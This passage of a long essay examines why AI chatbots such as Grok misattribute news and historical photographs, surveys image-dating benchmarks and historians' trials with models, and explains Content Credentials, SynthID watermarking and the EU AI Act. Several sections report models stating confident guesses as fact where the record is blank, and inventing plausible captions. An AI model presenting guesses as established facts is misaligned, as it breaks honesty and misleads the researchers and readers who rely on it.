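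Grok made similar mistakes with other pictures from Gaza. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) traced a picture of a girl begging for food to an Associated Press photographer, who had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok had identified her as a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. It also placed a picture of Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old, in Yemen in 2016. The agency's database had the correct place and date for both pictures.

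Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that such errors reflect a model's training data and later fine-tuning. Even if he is right, the data need not have contained false captions. AFP reported Grok's mistake about Mariam four days after al-Qattaa took the photograph, too soon for any caption of it to have reached Grok through ordinary training. Grok may instead have learned from correctly labelled pictures of Yemen's famine that a starving child in a news photograph is probably Yemeni.

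*False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports another explanation from Adam Berry, a data scientist at the University of Technology Sydney. Berry said it was hard to say why Grok had failed, but he pointed to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which could have led it to discount news reports about Gaza. Berry also suggested that Grok might be repeating phrases that fact-checkers often use. Grok's answer about the girl begging for food fits this idea, since it misattributed the picture and also warned users about "recent misattributions".

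A chatbot's mistake can also create new false captions. Users repeated Grok's answers on X and Facebook, sometimes with the pictures. If websites copied those posts, a later crawl could add the photographs from Gaza to training data with text that places them in Yemen, even though false captions did not cause Grok's original error.

### Other explanations

These errors have at least five plausible causes besides false captions in the training data: searching with words, strong expectations, weak retrieval, older models, and misleading prompts. Several may contribute to the same mistake.

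Chatbots handle news much better when the question is in words than when it depends on a picture. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports. The best models got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right but did worse when they had to write their own answers. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by other countries. Their search tools can therefore often find current facts, and they may struggle with pictures because they have trouble turning an image into a useful search query.

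Many of the errors about places come from strong associations between a feature and a location. In August 2025 Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* used 20 of the group's own holiday photographs. One showed a beach with a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. In an earlier round, most models had placed it in Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. No one had published the photograph, so the models could not have learned a false caption for it.

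According to PolitiFact, ChatGPT and Grok wrongly linked June 2025 photographs of troops in Los Angeles to the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. As in the Gaza cases, the chatbots misidentified a recent event as an older one that had probably appeared much more often in their training data.

Better retrieval helps some models more than others. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to date and locate New York Times photographs without a reverse image search. They then gave each model three related articles that did not contain the photograph. One model's share of exactly correct locations rose from 16.0% to 33.4%, while another's rose only from 32.5% to 35.5%. Even with the articles, no model got more than 5% of the dates exactly right.

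The age of the model also affects how useful web search is. The table gives the errors that Rothermel and colleagues measured on claims with images, where lower is better:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.14 |

Web search reduced the errors of the three newer models but not those of GPT-4o, a much older one. The researchers excluded sources published after each claim appeared, so the models could not look up the later fact-check.

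Newer models aren't always better at recognising places. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high on Bellingcat's own holiday photographs, but the Tow Center found it better on news photographs. This is probably because GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, which helps with an agency picture that many websites have published but not with an unpublished holiday photograph.

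The prompt can also suggest a wrong answer. In one task from *GeoContext* (2026), a model sees a street picture with a claimed location and must decide whether the claim is accurate to within a stated distance. *GeoContext* identifies confirming false claims as one of two ways models fail. A user who asks whether a picture shows Karsa may therefore get a different answer from one who asks where it was taken.

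### How to isolate the effect of false captions

Rothermel and colleagues provide indirect evidence about training. Without web search, the average error was roughly 0.6 on claims from before a model's training data ended and more than 0.8 on later ones, apparently because the models had learned many of the older claims together with the fact-checkers' verdicts. For these claims, the web record seems to have helped more than it harmed. But professional fact-checkers had examined all of them. When nobody has noticed a wrong date, there is no published correction for a model to learn.

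A more direct test would use photographs with well-documented origins that each circulate with one specific false caption. In one group, the false caption would have spread before the model's training data ended, and in the other only afterwards. All the false captions would have to name events from before that date, so that the training data could cover those events in both groups. The researchers would also match the groups for the fame of the events and the number of correct captions available before the cut-off.

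They would then show the model each picture with web search turned off and count how often it gave that exact false caption. The pictures of Mariam Dawwas and Yazan Abu Ful would belong in the second group. Strong expectations should produce such errors in both groups, so a higher rate in the first would suggest that the model had learned the false captions in training. If the true rates were 20% and 10%, the researchers would need about 200 photographs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

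Repeating the questions under other conditions would help to separate the remaining explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Search by verbal description | Replace text search with a real reverse image search | Far fewer errors |
| Weak retrieval | Give the model the agency's caption page | Far fewer errors |
| Old model version | Use a newer version with the same tools | Fewer errors |
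| Misleading prompt | Remove the claimed place and any instruction about biased media | Fewer errors |

With an open model, researchers could also train matched copies with and without the false captions. Companies could do the same with smaller versions of their own models.

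## Tests of what models know about historical pictures

When chatbots get the origin of a news photograph wrong, the cause is often how they search. Museum and archive pictures allow a different test, because curators have already recorded where and when most of them originated. Researchers can give a model only the picture and compare its answer with the record, so the result depends on what the model can see and what it learned in training.

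### Golf carts before 1930

In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice objects that don't belong in an old photograph. They collected 8,456 pictures of eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929, from Wikimedia Commons, the Library of Congress and two other public collections. A Gemini model discarded those without clear signs of their period, leaving 3,489. For each of these, the model picked the most natural-looking addition from a list of 45 objects that became common only after 1930, such as golf carts, jeeps and helicopters. Another Gemini model then added the object to the picture. Two people checked each result for mistakes in scale, placement and photographic style, and 1,600 pictures passed.

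The researchers asked 18 models whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with a stated country and period. They also inserted objects that did belong to the period into 572 photographs, to check that models weren't simply reacting to signs of editing. The table covers only pictures in which a model had correctly seen the inserted object:

| Model | Rejected scenes with a later object | Accepted scenes with a period object |
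|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 99.6% |

Human volunteers rejected 88.9% of the scenes containing an object from a later period, while most of the 14 open models rejected fewer than half. For most countries, Llama 3.2 11B was the best model at detecting these objects, but it rejected only 22.8% of the scenes in which it had detected one.

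The model that catches the most fakes may not be the best one for screening an archive, because it may also flag more genuine pictures. Suppose the rates in the table held for 10,000 photographs, of which 100 contained a later object. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 91 of them but also flag about 390 genuine pictures. GPT-4o would catch 74 and flag about 40 genuine pictures, although the estimate of 40 is based on only two mistakes in the test.

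To find out why models failed, Park and colleagues asked six of them to give evidence for their answers on 84 difficult pairs of original and altered photographs. The models mentioned the inserted object in 165 of 175 correct answers but in only 28 of 329 wrong ones. The models had detected the object when asked about it directly, but mostly didn't use it when judging the whole scene. When the researchers named the object and said when it came into use, GPT-4o's score on these pairs rose from 10.7% to 92.9%, while Llama's stayed at 4.8%. The hint also drew attention to the object, so the improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4o had lacked the date or overlooked the object.

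Gemini models helped to build the test and also scored highest on it. They still scored highest when an OpenAI model did the painting, but Gemini had again chosen the photographs and objects. None of the tested models is newer than 2025, so current models may well do better.

A larger limitation is that real fakes can be much subtler. The test includes nothing like the helmet that the army introduced after Gallipoli, because the researchers left out objects whose dates vary from country to country. The method also can't detect a misattribution like that of the Velm photograph, because nothing in the picture would be out of place in 2023.

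### Old objects and worn objects

Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied a related error. They define cultural anachronism as interpreting a historical object through materials, techniques or ideas that don't belong to its time. Their 600 multiple-choice questions concern Indian artefacts from prehistory to the modern period. GPT-5.2 did best of the ten models they tested:

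| Task | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the materials that did not yet exist | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| Name the period | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Find the object from a different period | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Pick the available manufacturing techniques | 56.0% | 6.3% |
| Find three objects from the same period | 45.2% | 10.0% |
| Put four objects in order of age | 37.2% | 4.2% |
| All questions | 58.7% | 12.8% |

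The model did best on questions that can largely be answered from general knowledge. Anyone who knows that synthetic dyes are modern can rule them out for a medieval object after only a glance at the picture. Putting four objects in order requires examining each one more closely, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong.

Some errors came from judging an object's age by its condition. GPT-5.2 placed a well-preserved seal from the Bronze Age after a weathered sculpture from the Classical period, which began about 2,000 years after the Bronze Age ended. Models also grouped terracotta objects together regardless of date. When the visual details were ambiguous, they tended to choose a period that was too late. Ranjan and colleagues suggest this may reflect a shortage of older material in the training data. When models named the wrong period, they were only one period out 68% of the time.

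The researchers conclude that the problem is fundamental and not a matter of scale. Their results only partly support this. In each of the three open model families they tested at two sizes, the larger model scored higher, in one case by 13 percentage points.

### Style and the record

A model can get some of the facts in a museum catalogue entry right without knowing what the object is. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 750 ceramics, paintings, metalwork pieces and sculptures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. Nine models saw only an image of each object and had to supply its title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. Another model compared their answers with the curators' records, and agreed with human judges on about 88% of fields.

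On average, the models got between 36% and 50% of the fields right, but they got all five right for only 2% to 8% of the objects. Part of the drop is expected, because all five answers must be right at once. GPT-5.4-mini's scores on the separate fields ranged from 35% to 59%, so if its successes had been independent, it would have got all five fields right for about 2% of the objects. It did so for 7.9%, which means its correct answers cluster on certain objects that it seems to know as a whole. The title field was also rather strict, since a correct description could fail to match the museum's short name. Without the title field, the share of fully correct records across all models rises from 6.0% to 13.3%.

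A butter pat (a small dish for butter) was made by the Union Porcelain Works in the United States in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini identified it as European, Qwen-VL-Max as Japanese and Pixtral-12B as Chinese. GPT-4.1-mini also attributed an American celery vase to a Dutch Delftware workshop. Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the Union Porcelain Works as the maker of a serving dish but gave the dish's origin as France or Germany. The model had evidently learned something about the factory but did not use it to work out where the dish came from.

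Jiang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the style an object resembles than on the record of its making. They think this happens because training on images and text links an object to things that look like it. This is plausible and fits the way Grok has repeatedly placed starving children from Gaza in Yemen. But the researchers give only examples of the pattern and don't count how often it occurs. Potters copied foreign styles on purpose, so a curator who saw only a photograph might make the same mistake. Unlike the model, a curator can also turn the object over, look for a maker's mark and consult the acquisition file.

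The creator scores are also inflated, because a model earned credit for answering "unknown" when the museum didn't know either. On the 423 objects with a named creator, GPT-4.1-mini was right 15.6% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 13.5%. Where the museum had left a field empty, models still gave a definite answer about 35% of the time. Some of those answers may be true, but many are probably guesses presented as facts, which is a failure of honesty as well as knowledge.

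### Temporal entanglement

A model may date a picture correctly using the wrong evidence. Suppose museums had photographed most of their Renaissance paintings in colour but scanned most of their Victorian prints from microfilm. A model could then learn to tell the two periods apart by the quality of the reproduction. It would do well on pictures from those museums but badly on a Victorian print photographed in colour.

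*Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models* (Schneider and Bell, 2026) calls this kind of problem temporal entanglement. When a model appears to date a work, its estimate also reflects how institutions collected, preserved, catalogued and digitised such works. Museums keep some kinds of art and neglect others, so the styles a model associates with a century depend partly on what collectors valued.

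Schneider and Bell took 6,000 artworks from Wikidata, a public database, with 500 from each half-century between 1401 and 2000. They passed the images through existing visual encoders without changing them, and trained a separate program to predict the year from each encoder's output. With CLIP, which was trained on pictures and text, the predictions for 600 test works were wrong by 66 years on average, compared with 144 years for a method that ignored the image. Two other encoders trained on pictures and text were wrong by 68 and 71 years, and two trained on pictures alone by 87 and 102. Text may therefore help a model learn what different periods look like, although the encoders also differed in size and training data. If text does help, false dates in captions could weaken that ability.

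The study shows that the encoders contain information about dates, but it offers much less evidence about where that information comes from. The program dated fifteenth-century works 87 years too late on average and twentieth-century works 69 years too early, but any method that guesses closer to the middle of the range when uncertain will make errors in the same directions. The evidence for entanglement consists mainly of selected examples, such as non-Western objects that the program seemed to fit into a European chronology. Schneider and Bell say that their experiments are not designed to establish causes. A more direct test would use prints that several museums own and have digitised separately. If the predicted date changed with the scan, the reproduction would have to be affecting it.

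Schneider and Bell's most instructive example may be an error in the record. Wikidata dates a drawing by de Coxie, *Design for the Front of a Pulpit*, to 1961, and the program dated it much earlier. Schneider and Bell suggest that the program was responding to the religious subject and old-fashioned ornament. But the Coxies were a family of Flemish painters active from the sixteenth century to the early eighteenth, so 1961 could easily be a slip for 1691. If it is, the program's date was closer to the truth than Wikidata's, and the test wrongly counted it as a large error.

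### Captions that models write for libraries

Libraries hold far more pictures than their staff could describe, and models can now describe them cheaply. Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) extracted 22.6 million illustrations, charts and other visual elements from 983,004 digitised books at Harvard Library for *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano wrote captions for 18.5 million of them. The captioning cost $4,441, including captions the team later filtered out.

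The model received each picture together with the text on its page. It was told to describe what was visible in at most 50 words, to use the page text only as support, and to write something generic such as "a building" when unsure. Most of the errors in *Pothen* should be rare here, because the model didn't have to name a maker or a date. But many captions will leave out names the book supplies, as also happens when training sets are recaptioned.

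The instructions didn't always work. In one case, the scan included a finger of the person holding the book, and the software extracted it as an illustration. The page was about the soroban, a Japanese abacus, so the caption describes a person demonstrating one, including its beads and central beam. Mendez and colleagues warn that such models can produce plausible but false descriptions, and they suspect that ambiguous historical pictures make this more likely. They present the captions as an experiment and haven't published an error rate, but if 1% were seriously wrong, that would be 185,000 captions.

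A false description can also reverse the meaning of a picture. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) asked an AI system to describe an antisemitic German election poster. The system confidently identified caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealised "Aryans". A blind researcher who relied on that description would have no way of noticing the error.

*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of using a mostly accurate model to read nineteenth-century prison registers from Havana. When the model errs, it typically leaves something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, because someone who checks each statement in the transcription against the page will find the inventions but must reread the whole page to find what is missing.

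Harvard's dataset is meant for training AI models, among other uses, and its creators hope it will help correct current models' bias towards contemporary images. They label every field by origin. Fields with names ending in "_src" hold source data, those ending in "_gen" hold computed data, and those ending in "_exp" hold experimental data, including the captions. A developer can easily exclude the captions or use the printed text of the page instead.

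The "_exp" label would probably be lost in ordinary copying. If a local history website used one of the pictures and pasted in its caption as alt text, the label would disappear, and a crawler that collects alt text would treat the caption like any other. This would usually do no harm, and an accurate description of an engraving is better training data than a file name. But one model wrote all 18.5 million captions, so if it regularly misreads a certain kind of uniform or ritual object, the same error could appear in thousands of them.

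### Historians' trials

All these tests measure what a model can do with only a picture and its training, but historians rarely work from memory. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, November 2026) reports a trial in which a model could look things up. Humphries, a Canadian historian, had tried for years to discover who made an anonymous sketchbook at Yale's Beinecke Library. The sketchbook records an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and only three of its pages are dated. He gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which named the artist after searching for 22 minutes.

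Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) sets out the evidence that the Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army, made the album. A Montreal fur trader's diary mentions that Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808, which fits a drawing, dated 8 June, of a waterfall at what is now Ottawa. The model then found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis that referred to Chabot's own diary of the journey, preserved on microfilm. It predicted that this diary would settle who made the album, and Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook. In the entry for 18 June, Chabot arrives at Fort St. Joseph, writes "I made a sketch", and describes the view that appears in the sketchbook.

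Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also correctly named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. Its answer was a good hypothesis, but it lacked the means of checking that Astra's answer included.

The model could not simply have copied the answer from the web. In a follow-up, *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) reports that Abe Zettek, a curator at Fort William Historical Park, and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier for a museum exhibition but had published nothing online. Their independent work makes the attribution more secure. It also suggests that this was a realistic problem for a historian rather than a puzzle that happened to suit a machine.

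This is strong evidence that consulting sources can make up for missing knowledge, at least in a good case, but it is only one case. In a second task that Humphries describes, GPT-6.2 Astra corrected an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's account book by checking whether the handwritten quantities, prices and totals added up. Photographs have no comparable built-in check, so a caption that names Karsa instead of Velm could not be caught this way.

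Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, has had more mixed results over two and a half years with several chatbots. With their help, she has found Japanese foreign ministry records she didn't know existed and built archival databases in days instead of months. But when she asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, it named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author. In the same session it correctly pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. In a later session it answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book, and in a third it recommended a neo-Nazi edition as a scholarly resource. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart.

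Waddington believes that such failures are built into the technology and won't disappear with updates. Her examples can't establish this, because she often doesn't say which version of a chatbot she used, and many of the sessions must predate the models in Humphries's trials. The examples do show how much both historians' successes depended on checking. Humphries compared the handwriting himself, and Waddington looked up the diary entry. She points out that she caught the errors because, unlike a student, she already knew the subject.

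The sketchbook was also an easier test than a mislabelled picture in that its catalogue entry left the artist's name blank, so the model had no false name to overcome. Nobody has yet run such a trial with pictures whose published attributions are known to be false.

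## Provenance records in archives and their limits

Chatbots and historians often have to work out where a photograph came from because it reaches them without a reliable provenance. Archivists use this term for the record of where an item came from, who has held it and what they did to it. Technology companies now offer two ways to supply part of that record. Content Credentials attach a signed record to a media file, and watermarks hide a mark in the picture itself, but neither can establish that a caption is true.

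### How Content Credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, writes a standard for provenance records. In an example from its specification, someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the standard, and the camera records a series of statements, called assertions, which include details about the camera and a thumbnail of the image.

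The camera also records a hash of the photograph. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The function's designers intended that nobody could find a second file with the same number, so the hash ties the statements to this particular photograph.

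The camera then lists the assertions in a document called a claim and signs it. Signing uses a pair of keys. The private key is secret and produces the signature, and the public key lets anyone check the signature but not create one:

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

valid or invalid = Verify(public key, claim, signature)

A certificate connects the public key to a named organisation. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file.

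If a newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest with a new hash, a note of the crop, and a reference to the earlier version, which the standard calls an ingredient. Each later edit can add another manifest in the same way. C2PA's guidance for developers provides an "update manifest" for changing the record without changing the picture, for example to add or remove a statement.

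A reader's software starts with the newest manifest. According to C2PA's specification, it validates the signature and time-stamp, checks whether the signing credential has been revoked, and examines the assertions. It then checks each ingredient and confirms that the picture still matches its hash.

The signature on a provenance record usually identifies a company, not a person. *Identity Assertion*, a 2024 draft specification, explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the hardware or software that made the claim. The draft describes an extra assertion that lets a photographer or editor prove control of a digital identity and state their own role.

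### A valid signature on a false caption

Suppose the blogger opens his copy of the Velm photograph in an editing program that supports Content Credentials. He types "Flood in Karsa, June 2023" into the description field and exports the file, and the program signs the result. A reader who checks the file would learn the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the picture or the description since the program signed them? | No |
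| Whose signature is it? | The company that makes the program |
| When did the program sign the file? | June 2023 |
| Does the record mention any use of AI? | No |
| Does the photograph show Karsa in June 2023? | The software cannot check this |

The first four answers are correct, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the caption is accurate. If the blogger had added an identity assertion, the reader would also know whom to ask about the caption. A signature is good evidence of who made a statement, and it exposes later tampering, but an honest mistake or a lie can also be validly signed.

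Murray and Sternfeld (2026) make the same distinction in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper for libraries, archives and museums. They point out that trusting that a source is authentic does not mean trusting that its content is true, which researchers and subject experts have to judge.

Signatures from suppliers would have done little to stop SalamPix, because a valid signature would only have confirmed who sent the pictures, which Abaca and ANP already knew. Requiring a camera manifest for every picture would have been more useful, because the photographer had taken his files from someone else's platform. A determined forger could still get around that rule by photographing a generated picture displayed on a good screen.

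Such a rule would also exclude genuine work by anyone without a suitable camera. Murray and Sternfeld warn that a detailed record of the creator, time and coordinates can endanger people once it leaves the institution that made it. For someone photographing security forces in Tehran, that risk could outweigh the benefit of having the record.

### Photographs older than the standard

A print from 1941 has no provenance manifest from its camera, so an archive can sign it only after digitising it. The signature covers the scan and whatever the archive writes about it, but is not evidence of what happened in front of the camera.

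*2025 Content Credentials Progress Report* (Zellner, Sluzenski and Warner, 2025) lists eight fields that Northwestern University Libraries in Illinois would include in Content Credentials: the host institution, terms of use, title, date, format, creator, a catalogue number or collection name, and a permanent identifier. The title, date and creator would come from existing catalogue data. There is no separate field for the place a picture shows, so a place name would appear only if the title contained it.

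If a library using these fields had digitised the Berdychiv photograph before Matthäus's research, it might well have signed the title "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa". The record would have passed every check, and the library's signature would have lent credibility to the wrong city.

The permanent identifier may be the most valuable field, because it leads back to the library's entry, which staff can correct. Zellner and colleagues also consider storing the credentials in the library's repository and linking to them instead of embedding them in the file. Staff could then update the credentials, which they can't do when the credentials are embedded in a copy someone has already downloaded.

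Signing scans would still help readers identify invented archive photographs. Some of the AI-generated concentration camp posts that Possin collected imitate worn prints, and none could have had a valid signature from a memorial's collection. But readers would have to know to expect a signature, and a missing one is no evidence of forgery as long as most genuine scans are unsigned.

### How far archives have got

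The Library of Congress set up a group in January 2025 to study the Content Credentials standard with other libraries, archives, museums and government bodies. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) presents 14 "user stories", each phrased as a question. The questions include how Content Credentials could record the AI tools used in writing a catalogue description, link an access copy to its original, or show that a redacted document is authentic.

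In the group's white paper, published in February 2026, Murray and Sternfeld explain why archives might want Content Credentials. Archives have long kept careful provenance records, and since the 2000s they have had a standard format, PREMIS, for documenting changes to digital files. But these records stay in the archive's own systems. When pictures spread through social media and other websites, the metadata was often removed or separated from them, so viewers there could not see the provenance even though the archive had recorded it accurately. With Content Credentials, a file could include a signed statement that it is an access copy, that AI processed it under a documented policy, or that staff checked its integrity.

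The paper also describes serious obstacles. Archives would need new systems and trained staff, and many are already short of money. They could become dependent on vendors whose methods they don't understand well enough to verify. AI tools may change faster than archives can adapt. Murray and Sternfeld also worry that, without human review, people will mistake automated signals for endorsements, as readers of the signed Karsa caption might.

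Some doubts concern the C2PA standard itself. A reader commented under the Library's announcement that attackers can alter provenance metadata and forge watermarks, and that simpler and more robust methods exist. Potter and colleagues replied that C2PA was only one option. Zellner and colleagues mention concern about the standard's close ties to Adobe and the limited influence of cultural institutions, but they decided to pursue it because the infrastructure exists and many organisations already support it.

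By December 2025, Northwestern's team had consulted colleagues, made mock-ups and chosen the fields, but it had not tested signing. The university could get free certificates of a type the standard accepts, though nobody on campus had created one. Its repository software also did not embed a record of what it did to a file, so the file's edit history would have been missing those steps.

Two other projects have gone further with different methods. One of them, ARCHANGEL, ran from 2017 to 2019 and brought together the UK's National Archives, two universities and the Open Data Institute. It stored digital fingerprints of records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that several institutions maintain so that none can alter past entries unnoticed. In a trial on a small collection of videos, the system checked for tampering while ignoring harmless changes in file format. The trial could handle only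 256 minutes of material, and every participating archive would have needed staff and equipment to maintain the ledger.

Starling Lab, a partnership between Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, is developing similar methods for practical use. It aims first to protect the foundation's 56,000 recorded testimonies by Holocaust survivors. It currently uses C2PA to record details such as time, location and the device's signature, then registers the encrypted files on a blockchain.

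These projects protect a record against later changes but don't test whether its description was right to begin with. The early adopters of Content Credentials that Murray and Sternfeld list are commercial products, including Google's Pixel 10 phones, Sony cameras and Ring doorbells, so new pictures will probably get credentials long before most historical ones.

### Lost metadata and watermarks

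An embedded record is useful only while it stays in the file. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports that none of 200 supposedly AI-generated pictures from X contained Content Credentials, because X removes this metadata when a user uploads a file. This agrees with IPTC's tests of embedded captions on social media. Ali did not compare files before and after uploading, so the result doesn't show how many had credentials to lose. Zellner and colleagues note that image servers make it harder to keep provenance information with a picture, so libraries may have a similar problem on their own websites.

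Watermarks offer a partial solution because the mark is in the pixels. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes small changes to a generated picture that people can't see but its detection software can recognise. The watermark can survive ordinary processing, such as compression, that would remove metadata. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to its images too.

Ali tested OpenAI's version on pictures that people had posted on X as the work of its GPT-Image-2 model. Only 36 of the 200, or 18%, had the watermark. The dates explain most of this low figure:

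| Date posted on X | Pictures | With SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| 21–24 April 2026 | 145 | 0 |
| 25–28 April 2026 | 55 | 36 (65%) |
| Total | 200 | 36 (18%) |

OpenAI apparently began adding the watermark around 25 April, almost a month before announcing it. The 18% mainly reflects how many of the pictures appeared before that date, so it is a poor estimate of how well the watermark works today. The 65% is more relevant, but it is based on only 55 pictures, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 52% and 77%.

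A third of the later pictures had no detectable mark, for several possible reasons. People may have posted some of them days after making them, or OpenAI may have introduced the watermark gradually. X's processing could have damaged the watermark. Some of the pictures may also have come from other generators, because Ali could not verify their origin. Hive's commercial detector flagged 168 of the 200 as AI-generated but attributed only 117 of those to GPT-Image-2. Either the detector often named the wrong generator, or the test set contained misattributed pictures.

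The watermark produced no false alarms on 200 genuine photographs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8%. Google has evaluated a related version set to wrongly flag 0.1% of genuine pictures. German agencies reported a share of generated pictures equal to 15 in 100,000. In a catalogue of 100,000 pictures with that share, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms. If the watermark were detectable in 65% of the generated pictures, the search would find about ten of the 15.

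Combining methods worked better in Ali's test, which compared SynthID with Hive's detector and three open-source ones. Each of the 36 watermarked pictures triggered at least one detector besides SynthID. Requiring any two of the five methods to agree caught 183 of the 200 generated pictures and wrongly flagged four of the 200 genuine ones. The genuine pictures were Flickr uploads from 2004 to 2014, so the result may not hold for scans of worn prints or for recent phone photographs.

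A curator can infer little from a missing watermark, because only some companies' generators add SynthID. A SynthID check would presumably have missed the SalamPix picture with traces of Flux 2, another company's generator. A picture with the watermark can still show a real scene, as the enhanced picture of the pilot in Kuwait did.

### The memorials' letter and the EU's marking law

On 13 January 2026, German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to social media companies about invented pictures of Nazi crimes (Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). The first signatories include the memorials at Buchenwald, Dachau, Neuengamme and Ravensbrück, the Arolsen Archives and the Jewish Museum Berlin. The signatories believe that some accounts publish such pictures for advertising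 revenue and others to spread revisionist history, and that the pictures make people doubt authentic documents.

The letter asks platforms to act against distorted history before users report it, let users report it as misinformation, stop paying accounts that spread it, and work with memorials to detect it. It also asks them to label all AI-generated content and remove posts that break this rule. CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* reports that the German government joined the demand for platforms to stop the spread of these pictures.

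Months later, Possin's sample from the summer of 2026 showed that Facebook was still far from labelling everything. No comparable sample exists from before the letter, so the letter's effect is unknown.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, and to provide a way of detecting the mark. The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

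Companies don't have to retroactively mark content from before 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, though Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The SalamPix pictures, the invented Gallipoli rescue and almost all of Possin's posts are therefore exempt. The rule for existing systems is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect on the web.

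In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to support the law. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* reports that the code generally calls for several layers of machine-readable marking. This is sensible because a watermark may remain after a website removes the metadata. But Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, so it doesn't by itself require a website to preserve either mark.

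The law also has exceptions that matter for historical pictures. The guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July exclude AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. The law would seem to cover a picture altered with AI to add tears to a protester's face. An enhanced video frame is harder to classify because the software may change only a few details, but in the picture of Alex Pretti one of those details was whether he held a phone or a weapon.

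The guidelines exclude short outputs such as image captions and alt text, so a company can generate millions of captions for historical photographs without marking any as AI-written. This exclusion may be reasonable for an accessibility tool, but web-scale datasets get most of their captions from alt text.

### What reaches a training set

Credentials could disappear at several stages between a website and a model. Common Crawl mostly saves the code and text of web pages, not the picture files, and a dataset like LAION-5B has no field for a manifest. LAION-5B's watermark score estimates whether a picture has a visible watermark, such as a stock agency's logo, and doesn't detect SynthID.

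A developer who downloads the original file may still receive embedded credentials. But software for preparing training data commonly shrinks and resaves pictures, which can remove the manifest that holds them or break its match with the image. Even an intact manifest would have no direct effect on training, because the visual encoder receives only pixels. A curator would have to read the manifest and use it to filter the data or to add the place, date and source to the caption. Experiments with source labels suggest that adding a source might have only a limited effect.

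The Library of Congress group's list includes two questions about training. The first is whether C2PA could identify datasets, and potentially limit access to them, according to whether people or AI created the content. The second is whether it could do the same according to copyright status. Both uses are proposals, and restricting access by copyright status could make historical errors worse. Suppose 200 of the 300 correctly captioned copies of the Velm photograph belonged to publishers that withheld their pictures from training. If the 700 copies naming Karsa were still available, the correct share would fall from 30% to 12.5%.

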